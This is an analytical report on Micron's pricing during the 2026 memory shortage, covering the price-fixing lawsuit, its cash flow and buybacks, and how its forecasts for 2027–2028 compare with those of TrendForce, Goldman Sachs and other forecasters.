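A lower price would not by itself have produced more memory. If Micron had charged phone makers half as much, they would have ordered more than it could deliver, and Micron would have had to choose among them some other way. Some buyers might have resold their allocation at the market price and kept the difference. Still, at high prices, the buyers who go without are usually those with the least money rather than the least need, since a cloud company, for example, can outbid a maker of cheap laptops.

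Micron has also stopped selling directly to the public. In December 2025 it announced that it would close Crucial, its brand of memory modules and SSDs for people who build or upgrade their own computers, and would ship the products only until February 2026. It said it wanted to improve supply for larger customers in faster-growing markets. The decision moved chips from one group of buyers to another without reducing the total, but it removed one of the best-known consumer brands from shops while prices were rising sharply.

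### Elon Musk's criticism

Elon Musk, whose companies need memory for cars and AI data centers, called the pricing of some memory makers "extortionate" in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk calls out memory makers over 'extortionate' chip pricing*. In the same remark, he said Micron had been "reasonable regarding future memory prices". Musk did not name the makers he was criticizing, but Tom's Hardware took them to be Samsung and SK Hynix.

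Micron's contracts may explain the praise. A buyer that signed an SCA with a ceiling in June was paying well below the market by the autumn, and Musk was talking about future prices, which SCAs set. But Musk was also speaking as a customer who has to negotiate with all three suppliers. Praising one and shaming the others is a sensible tactic for him, so the remark is weak evidence of how their prices compare.

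Tom's Hardware found the praise odd given Micron's profits, and put the company's gross margin at 81%. The gross margin was actually 87.0%, which strengthens the criticism; 81% is close to the operating margin of 80.7%. Micron can still be more reasonable than its rivals about 2028 while earning the highest margins in its history.

### The price-fixing suit

A more serious accusation is that the three large DRAM makers caused the shortage together. VGC reported that a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a group of buyers, accuses Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of fixing memory prices and holding back supply. The plaintiffs' claims have not been proven in court.

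According to the complaint, the companies cut production at the same time and "coordinated a pivot to HBM and exit from DDR3 and DDR4", two older generations of conventional DRAM. The plaintiffs argue that the companies kept moving resources to HBM even though it earned less profit per chip and the price of conventional DRAM was soaring. They also accuse some makers of abandoning whole sales channels for conventional DRAM, which may refer to Crucial.

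A company acting alone would normally make more of whatever earns the most. If all three companies instead favour HBM, the less profitable product, and the resulting shortage raises the price of everything else they sell, an agreement between them is one possible explanation. The plaintiffs are right about the margins, at least for Micron. Mehrotra acknowledged that its margins on HBM were lower than on conventional DRAM in 2026.

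There are also innocent explanations. Micron had allocated all its HBM for 2026 by the last quarter of 2025, before most of the rise in conventional DRAM prices, and could not easily break those agreements. A maker that abandoned HBM for a year of better margins might lose its place in the next generation of AI processors. As for cutting production, Micron expected the industry to ship roughly 25% more DRAM bits in 2026 than in 2025, so total output was growing, although supplies of the older types could still have fallen.

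US law makes such cases hard to win. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree on prices or output, but a company may charge what buyers will pay, and it may watch its rivals and independently make the same choice. In a market with three large sellers, each can see without speaking to the others that limiting supply keeps prices high. Plaintiffs must therefore offer facts that point to an actual agreement, such as messages, meetings, or decisions that would make no sense for a company acting alone.

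Both sides can cite the industry's legal history. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002, and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating with the Justice Department. But in 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a later suit that accused the same three companies of restricting DRAM supply from 2016. The judges held that the alleged conduct was at least as consistent with independent decisions as with a conspiracy.

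Public forecasts can play a part in such cases because competitors also listen to earnings calls. A chief executive who predicts years of tight supply tells rivals as well as investors that there is little need to cut prices. But a public forecast is not an agreement, and companies have a legitimate reason to tell shareholders what they expect.

### Micron's defense of high prices

Mehrotra defended high prices in June, three months before the headlines, in a television interview with CNBC's Jim Cramer. According to Sohail, he said that in 2023 certain customers had driven prices down to a third of their earlier level, which hurt Micron's margins and its ability to invest. He did not name the customers, but Sohail took him to mean Apple, which Micron had blamed before. Mehrotra added that Micron had still invested $10 billion during the slump.

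Micron's accounts support the claim about investment. In fiscal 2023 the company sold memory for less than it cost to make and lost $5.8 billion. It cut capital spending from about $12 billion to under $8 billion, so the $10 billion presumably included research. Plants the industry postponed in 2023 might have been producing memory by 2026.

The claim about customers is less convincing. Buyers could demand very low prices because makers had produced too much memory, after sales of PCs and phones fell from their pandemic peak. Apple used its bargaining power during the glut much as Micron is using its own during the shortage. Higher prices in 2023 would have left Micron with more money to invest, but it might not have added capacity for an AI boom that few people expected to be so large.

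SCAs with both a floor and a ceiling address the problem more fairly, since each side gives something up. Mehrotra told Cramer that these agreements would protect Micron's growth and margins when prices settled.

### How much of the money goes into plants

The other half of the defense is that today's high prices pay for the factories that will end the shortage. Micron's cash flow shows how far this is true. Operating cash flow is the money a business brings in after paying its running costs and taxes, and free cash flow is what remains after capital spending. The spring-quarter figures come from *Micron postQ* (Ansari and Garg, 2026), and the summer figures from 华尔街见闻.

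| | Spring quarter | Summer quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $25.4 billion | $44.0 billion |
| Capital spending | $7.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Free cash flow | $17.6 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Capital spending as a share of operating cash flow | 31% | 25% |

Micron brought in $18.6 billion more in the summer than in the spring and spent $3.0 billion of it, about a sixth, on additional plant and equipment. It could have paid for construction without the summer's price increases. At spring prices, and with lower taxes as a result, its operating cash flow would have been about $36 billion, more than three times its capital spending.

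Micron's capital spending will rise to about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027. At the summer's weekly rate, the company would bring in about $82 billion in cash over those six months, so the spending would take roughly 30% of it. If prices had been 60% lower, Micron would still have had about $15 billion a quarter, enough to cover the planned $12.5 billion. Customers' deposits provide more money for building.

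High prices pay for the new plants, but prices far below those of 2026 could have paid for them too. More money would not bring much more memory in 2027, because supply is limited mainly by construction time and the shortage of cleanroom space.

A memory maker also needs to earn more than the cost of building its fabs, because it has to save for slumps like the one in 2023, when Micron's shareholders bore the losses. Investors will finance a fab only if they expect it to be profitable over its whole life, most of which falls after the present shortage. Today's prices give them little assurance of that. The price floors in the SCAs give them more, because the floors apply when the new fabs will be selling their output.

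### The promise to shareholders

Much of the remaining cash will go to shareholders. On the September call, Murphy said that Micron expected to return 100% of its excess cash to them over time, mainly through share buybacks, and would start increasing these payments on 9 December 2026. Micron had already made this promise in June, when it also reported a record $30.2 billion in cash and investments, according to Dolphin Research's *MU (Trans)* (2026).

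The date is the second anniversary of Micron's final agreement with the US government under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The agreement gives Micron up to about $6 billion for its plants in Idaho and New York. Taxpayers are therefore paying for part of the new capacity, which makes it harder to argue that high memory prices are needed to finance it.

"Excess" presumably means whatever is left after Micron has paid for its plants and kept a reserve. In that case, the buybacks do not take money from the construction plan, and Micron could reduce them if the market weakened. The buybacks could still be very large. At the summer's weekly rate, Micron would bring in about $163 billion a year. Capital spending of just over $50 billion would leave some $110 billion, about 9% of the company's market value on the day of the call. If prices hold, shareholders stand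 to receive about twice as much from the shortage as Micron spends on new factories.

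## How the forecast compares with earlier ones, with other forecasters and with events since

Micron forecast the memory market on each of its five earnings calls between September 2025 and September 2026. On each call after the first, it predicted a longer or deeper shortage than before, except in March 2026, when it repeated its December forecast.

### Micron's forecasts since September 2025

| Date | Forecast for the market | Expected growth in the industry's DRAM shipments in 2026 |
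|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DRAM tighter in 2026; NAND market stronger | No figure |
| December 2025 | DRAM and NAND tight beyond 2026 | About 20% |
| March 2026 | Both tight beyond 2026 | Low twenties |
| June 2026 | Both tight beyond 2027; industry supply to improve gradually in 2028 | Low to mid-twenties |
| September 2026 | Both much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 | Mid-twenties |
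| November 2026 | Both years "even tighter" than 2026 | No new figure |

The forecast changed most between June and September 2026. On its June call, Micron said it expected industry supply "to improve gradually in 2028", and some readers took this to mean that shortages would ease that year. GamesRadar+'s *As Steam Machine and Xbox are latest to fall to the RAMpocalpyse* reported that shortages would probably not ease until 2028. In September, Mehrotra said he expected supply to be much tighter in 2028 than in 2026.

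Both statements could be true, since a market can tighten while output grows. Mehrotra had also said in June that Micron could not see when supply would catch up. But he is unlikely to have mentioned an improvement in 2028 if he already expected that year to be much tighter.

The forecast must have changed mainly because of demand, since Micron became slightly more optimistic about supply over the same months. 鲍 reports in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%* that Mehrotra said in September that demand had strengthened since the June call. Ten more customer agreements support his claim. However, Micron has published growth rates for supply in 2027 and 2028 but none for total demand, so outsiders cannot check the demand side of the forecast.

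In a remark that 24/7 Wall St. published on 23 November, Mehrotra repeated his September forecast, beginning with "We have said before". He said "even tighter" this time, which is milder than "much tighter", but he may not have chosen each word carefully when recalling an earlier statement. The remark added little, except to show that he stood by the forecast after seven weeks of weaker news about orders.

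### How the earlier forecasts did

Micron's sales forecasts for the next quarter are the easiest to score. It beat the top of its range four times in a row.

| Quarter | Revenue forecast (midpoint) | Actual revenue | Actual above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2025 | $12.5 billion | $13.6 billion | 9% |
| December 2025–February 2026 | $18.7 billion | $23.9 billion | 28% |
| March–May 2026 | $33.5 billion | $41.5 billion | 24% |
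| June–early September 2026 | $50.0 billion | $54.2 billion | 8% |

Prices caused most of the error in Micron's sales forecasts. In the winter quarter, Micron shipped only about 5% more DRAM than in the autumn, but its average DRAM price rose by roughly 65%. By the summer the company was forecasting its sales much more accurately, partly because prices were rising more slowly. It forecast sales of $61.5 billion for the quarter that ended on 3 December 2026, but has not yet announced the result.

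Micron correctly forecast in September 2025 that the DRAM market would tighten in 2026, but it badly underestimated how much. At the time, it expected demand for both DRAM and NAND to grow by a mid-teens percentage a year over the medium term. It would have ordered more equipment sooner if it had foreseen the shortage, but it planned capital spending of about $18 billion for fiscal 2026 and raised that later, to $20 billion in December and to more than $25 billion in March.

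Micron had trouble measuring even current demand. In September 2025 it expected worldwide server shipments to grow by about 10% that year. By 17 December it expected growth in the high teens, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). It also twice brought forward the date when it expected the HBM market to reach $100 billion a year, from 2030 to 2028 in the December remarks, and then to 2027 by June 2026.

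All these errors came from underestimating the boom. The record supports Micron's judgment that the market would tighten, and if the company is still underestimating demand, its September forecast may prove too cautious. But Micron was slow to recognize how strong the boom was, so it may also be slow to see it end.

The claim that memory supply would stay tight beyond 2026 cannot be checked until 2027. It looks likely to hold for DRAM but is in doubt for NAND, because TrendForce expects a NAND surplus as early as the first quarter of that year.

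### The slumps of 2018–19 and 2022–23

Mehrotra has led Micron through two slumps, and in both cases the company was confident shortly before prices collapsed.

In May 2018, when demand from cloud companies and phone makers was strong, Micron announced a plan to buy back $10 billion of its shares. In September it reported record annual revenue of $30.4 billion and described demand as healthy. Cloud companies then cut their orders to use up the memory they had stored, and phone sales weakened. Micron's quarterly revenue fell 43%, from $8.4 billion in the summer of 2018 to $4.8 billion three quarters later. Its annual net income fell from $14.1 billion in fiscal 2018 to $6.3 billion in fiscal 2019 and $2.7 billion in fiscal 2020.

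The second slump came faster. In March 2022 Mehrotra said that Micron was on track for record revenue in fiscal 2022, and revenue did reach $30.8 billion, slightly above the 2018 record. But most of that year's sales came before the slump began, and his forecast gave investors no warning of it. At the end of June, Micron forecast $7.2 billion for the summer quarter, down from $8.6 billion in the spring, and then took in only $6.6 billion. By the winter its quarterly revenue was $3.7 billion, and it lost $5.8 billion over fiscal 2023.

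Micron's forecast was 8% too high for the summer of 2022 and 8% too low for the summer of 2026. Both times, the company saw which way prices were moving but underestimated how far they would go.

Micron's long-run forecast held up better. At an investor event in May 2022, weeks before the collapse, the company forecast that the memory and storage market would reach $330 billion a year by 2030. DRAM revenue alone will be about twice that in 2026. Customers did eventually want far more memory, but that did not protect Micron's shareholders in 2023. Mehrotra's forecast for 2028 may likewise prove wrong even if he is right about demand over the decade.

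Unlike in earlier booms, Micron now has multi-year customer contracts with price floors and deposits. Memory makers also used to cut their cost per bit steadily, which let them lower prices and still make money. But in June, Micron forecast that its average DRAM cost per bit would rise, because newer products are more complex and the new fabs will be expensive to start up. Rising costs would make a return to the old prices less likely, but prices could still fall far below their present level.

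Inventories were also lower. Micron held enough inventory for 123 days of sales in March 2026, compared with 214 days in late 2022, and by September Murphy was calling inventories extremely tight. Customers' inventories, which started the slump of 2018, are harder to see.

Other differences make a slump more dangerous. Micron's gross margin was 87% in the summer of 2026, compared with a peak of about 61% in 2018, so prices can fall much further before they approach the cost of production. Micron estimated in March that data centers would take more than half of all DRAM and NAND bits in 2026, so a pause in buying by a few cloud companies would hurt more than it did in 2018.

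### TrendForce's case for an earlier easing

TrendForce has become the best-known skeptic about 2028, though it was very optimistic until recently. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies would increase capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It put memory's share of that spending at 47% in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

Those figures would have been hard to sustain, because cloud companies would have had to spend far more on memory in 2027 and less on everything else. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. Memory would take $93 of the 2026 total and $202 of the 2027 total. Spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall 9%, from $105 to $95.

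TrendForce gave these forecasts for conventional DRAM prices on 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The last column shows the price at the midpoint of each range.

| Quarter | Price increase | Price (third quarter of 2026 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2026 | 10–15% | 113 |
| January–March 2027 | 5–10% | 121 |
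| April–June 2027 | 3–8% | 128 |
| July–September 2027 | 0–5% | 131 |
| October–December 2027 | 0–5% | 134 |

At the midpoints, conventional DRAM would cost 19% more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026, a small increase after a year in which the average DRAM price nearly quadrupled.

A week later TrendForce cut its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1,153 billion for DRAM and $419 billion for NAND, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Those totals are still 69% and 29% above 2026. Most of the DRAM growth comes from price rises that have already happened, so it does not imply a much tighter market in 2027. The DRAM forecast implies 2026 revenue of about $680 billion, of which about $237 billion falls in the fourth quarter. Revenue for 2027 would be only about 22% above that quarter's annualized rate, and part of that increase would come from higher shipments.

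TrendForce cut its forecast because some cloud companies had begun to reduce their orders for server memory and data-center SSDs in the fourth quarter of 2026. These companies were Chinese, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *TrendForce знизила прогноз виручки ринку пам'яті на 2027 рік* (2026). Other cloud companies quickly took the DRAM they gave up, so TrendForce still expects DRAM to be tight throughout 2027. NAND had no such buyers waiting, and TrendForce expects demand for it to fall while output rises considerably.

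TrendForce forecasts that NAND contract prices will be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and decline from the second, as 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reported. It had expected them to rise by 15–20% in the quarter before. Mehrotra's forecast covers both DRAM and NAND, and TrendForce contradicts the NAND half. On 30 July, before his September call, TrendForce had already predicted that new plants and weak consumer demand would loosen the NAND market in the second half of 2027, according to 第一财经's *集邦咨询：2027年下半年NAND Flash供给将趋向宽松 价格可能面临修正压力* (2026). By November it expected the market to loosen about two quarters earlier than that.

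TrendForce's disagreement with Micron over DRAM is mainly about 2028. In TrendForce's central scenario, conventional DRAM contract prices first fall broadly in the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). TrendForce reasons that supply will keep growing, so the shortage will ease if growth in server shipments slows, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026).

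第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) lists several reasons TrendForce gave why data-center construction might slow. Changes in US policy could delay projects, Nvidia might change how it helps finance the smaller cloud companies that rent out its processors, and international tensions could affect where advanced chips go and who can rent them. Suppliers were therefore reviewing their production plans for 2027 and 2028. TrendForce said it was not yet clear how much these events would reduce demand, and it published a pessimistic scenario as well as its central one.

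TrendForce's forecast is hard to reconcile with Micron's for 2028. TrendForce expects price increases to shrink every quarter and then reverse, but a much tighter market should normally push prices up faster. A fall in prices would not by itself prove Mehrotra wrong, though. Prices could stay flat during a shortage if makers held them down to keep customers or if contracts capped them.

TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?* raised the possibility that memory would return to its earlier price, but advised readers to temper their expectations. If the average DRAM price followed TrendForce's path through 2027 and then fell by 10% every quarter, it would take almost four years to return to its 2025 level.

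### Other forecasts

Counterpoint also expects price increases to shrink, with prices stabilizing around the middle of 2027. Like TrendForce, it expects prices to stay high, so buyers would get little relief that year under either forecast.

Goldman Sachs is closer to Micron's forecast for 2027. It said in November that 2027 could be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, according to a headline summary in 第一财经. Supply would then be tighter than in 2026, as Mehrotra predicted. But Goldman was cautious about 2028 and sharply cut its price targets for Samsung and SK Hynix shares. An analyst can expect record profits next year and still lower a share's valuation, because that also depends on what happens after the boom.

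In June, IDC expected the memory shortage to last through 2027, according to the title of the forecast Swain cited. That forecast came before the autumn's order cuts.

| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, September | DRAM and NAND much tighter than in 2026 | Both much tighter than in 2026 |
| TrendForce, November | DRAM tight, prices flat by the second half; NAND in surplus | Conventional DRAM prices fall from the first quarter |
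| Counterpoint, November | DRAM prices stabilize around midyear | No forecast cited |
| Goldman Sachs, November | Possibly the tightest DRAM supply in fifteen years | Cautious |
| IDC, June | Shortage lasts through the year | No forecast cited |

The forecasters broadly agree that DRAM will stay scarce in 2027. Micron's forecast has the least support for NAND in 2027 and for the whole memory market in 2028.

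### Evidence from October to early December 2026

Contract prices kept rising in the fourth quarter. TrendForce's forecast for conventional DRAM was the same in mid-November as on 30 September, which suggests negotiations were going roughly as it had expected. Data centers were driving the increases while makers of consumer electronics struggled to absorb the cost, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

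A 32-gigabyte kit of DDR5, the current type of PC memory, cost about $675 on average in US shops at the end of November, and the price was still rising, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026). That is about $21 a gigabyte, compared with the average of $15 that makers received for all DRAM in the third quarter. Shop prices are weak evidence about 2027 because they include the profits of the module maker and the retailer and often lag contract prices.

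Smaller buyers reported a worsening shortage even as price rises slowed. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported in October that industry sources expected supply from the leading DRAM makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. Total output cannot be falling that much, since Micron expects the industry's shipments to grow. The sources were more likely describing the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts. An earlier article, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026), supports that reading. It linked the worsening imbalance to the makers' long-term agreements and drew on remarks by Gerry Chen, general manager of Team Group, which buys memory chips and sells modules.

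Kota Nosaka, who heads Micron's Japanese business, said in November that customers were receiving about half the DRAM they requested. He also expected AI to tighten the market further in 2027 and 2028, EconoTimes reported. Because he works for Micron, his remarks are not an independent check on Mehrotra's forecast. His figure would be more persuasive if Micron published it every quarter, so that outsiders could track it.

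The Korean makers also did well in the third quarter, with DRAM revenue of about $73 billion at Samsung and about $55 billion at SK Hynix, according to TrendForce. But growth in worldwide DRAM revenue slowed for the second quarter in a row. This fits a market that is still short of memory but tightening more slowly.

On 20 November Micron's shares fell by about 11%, and SK Hynix's and SanDisk's by 12%, according to 24/7 Wall St. The falls came five days before TrendForce cut its forecasts and during a wider fall in AI shares, so they do not show that investors had learned anything specific about memory. Strategists at the broker Schwab were worried about borrowing costs, noting that the yield on ten-year US government bonds had passed 5%, which makes data centers more expensive to finance. AI and chip shares had begun to recover by the end of the month.

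### Why agreement among makers counts for less

Other memory makers have acted much as Micron has. In October 2025 SK Hynix said that customers had already taken all the DRAM and NAND it would make in 2026. This supports Mehrotra's forecast less than it seems to, because memory makers all gain if buyers fear a shortage, and inflated requests from the same cloud companies would mislead them all.

Suppose a memory maker would predict a shortage before 90% of shortages, but also before 60% of the years without one. Its prediction would multiply the odds of a shortage by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6). Three such predictions made independently would multiply the odds by about 3.4, but if all three makers relied on the same inflated requests, the second and third predictions would add almost nothing. A single forecaster that predicted 80% of shortages and raised a false alarm in only 20% of other years would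 multiply the odds by 4.

TrendForce and Counterpoint do not sell memory, so they are more useful as a check. They are not fully independent, since they get much of their information from makers and buyers and also sell research to them. They can also be wrong. TrendForce, for example, changed its view of NAND a good deal between July and November. But it was willing to cut its forecast when orders weakened, while Micron repeated its own.

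Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which buys memory for its servers, reported lead times of more than 40 weeks and said that shortages might last through the second half of 2028, according to EconoTimes. HPE's warning is the best outside support for Micron's view of 2028 because memory buyers, unlike makers, want lower prices and so have less reason to predict a shortage. However, HPE does benefit if worried customers order their servers early.

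Buyers' spending is even better evidence, and in the autumn of 2026 it was mixed. Some cloud companies cut their orders, which suggests they no longer expected to need all the memory they had asked for. Others immediately bought the DRAM that became available, at some of the highest prices the industry had ever charged.
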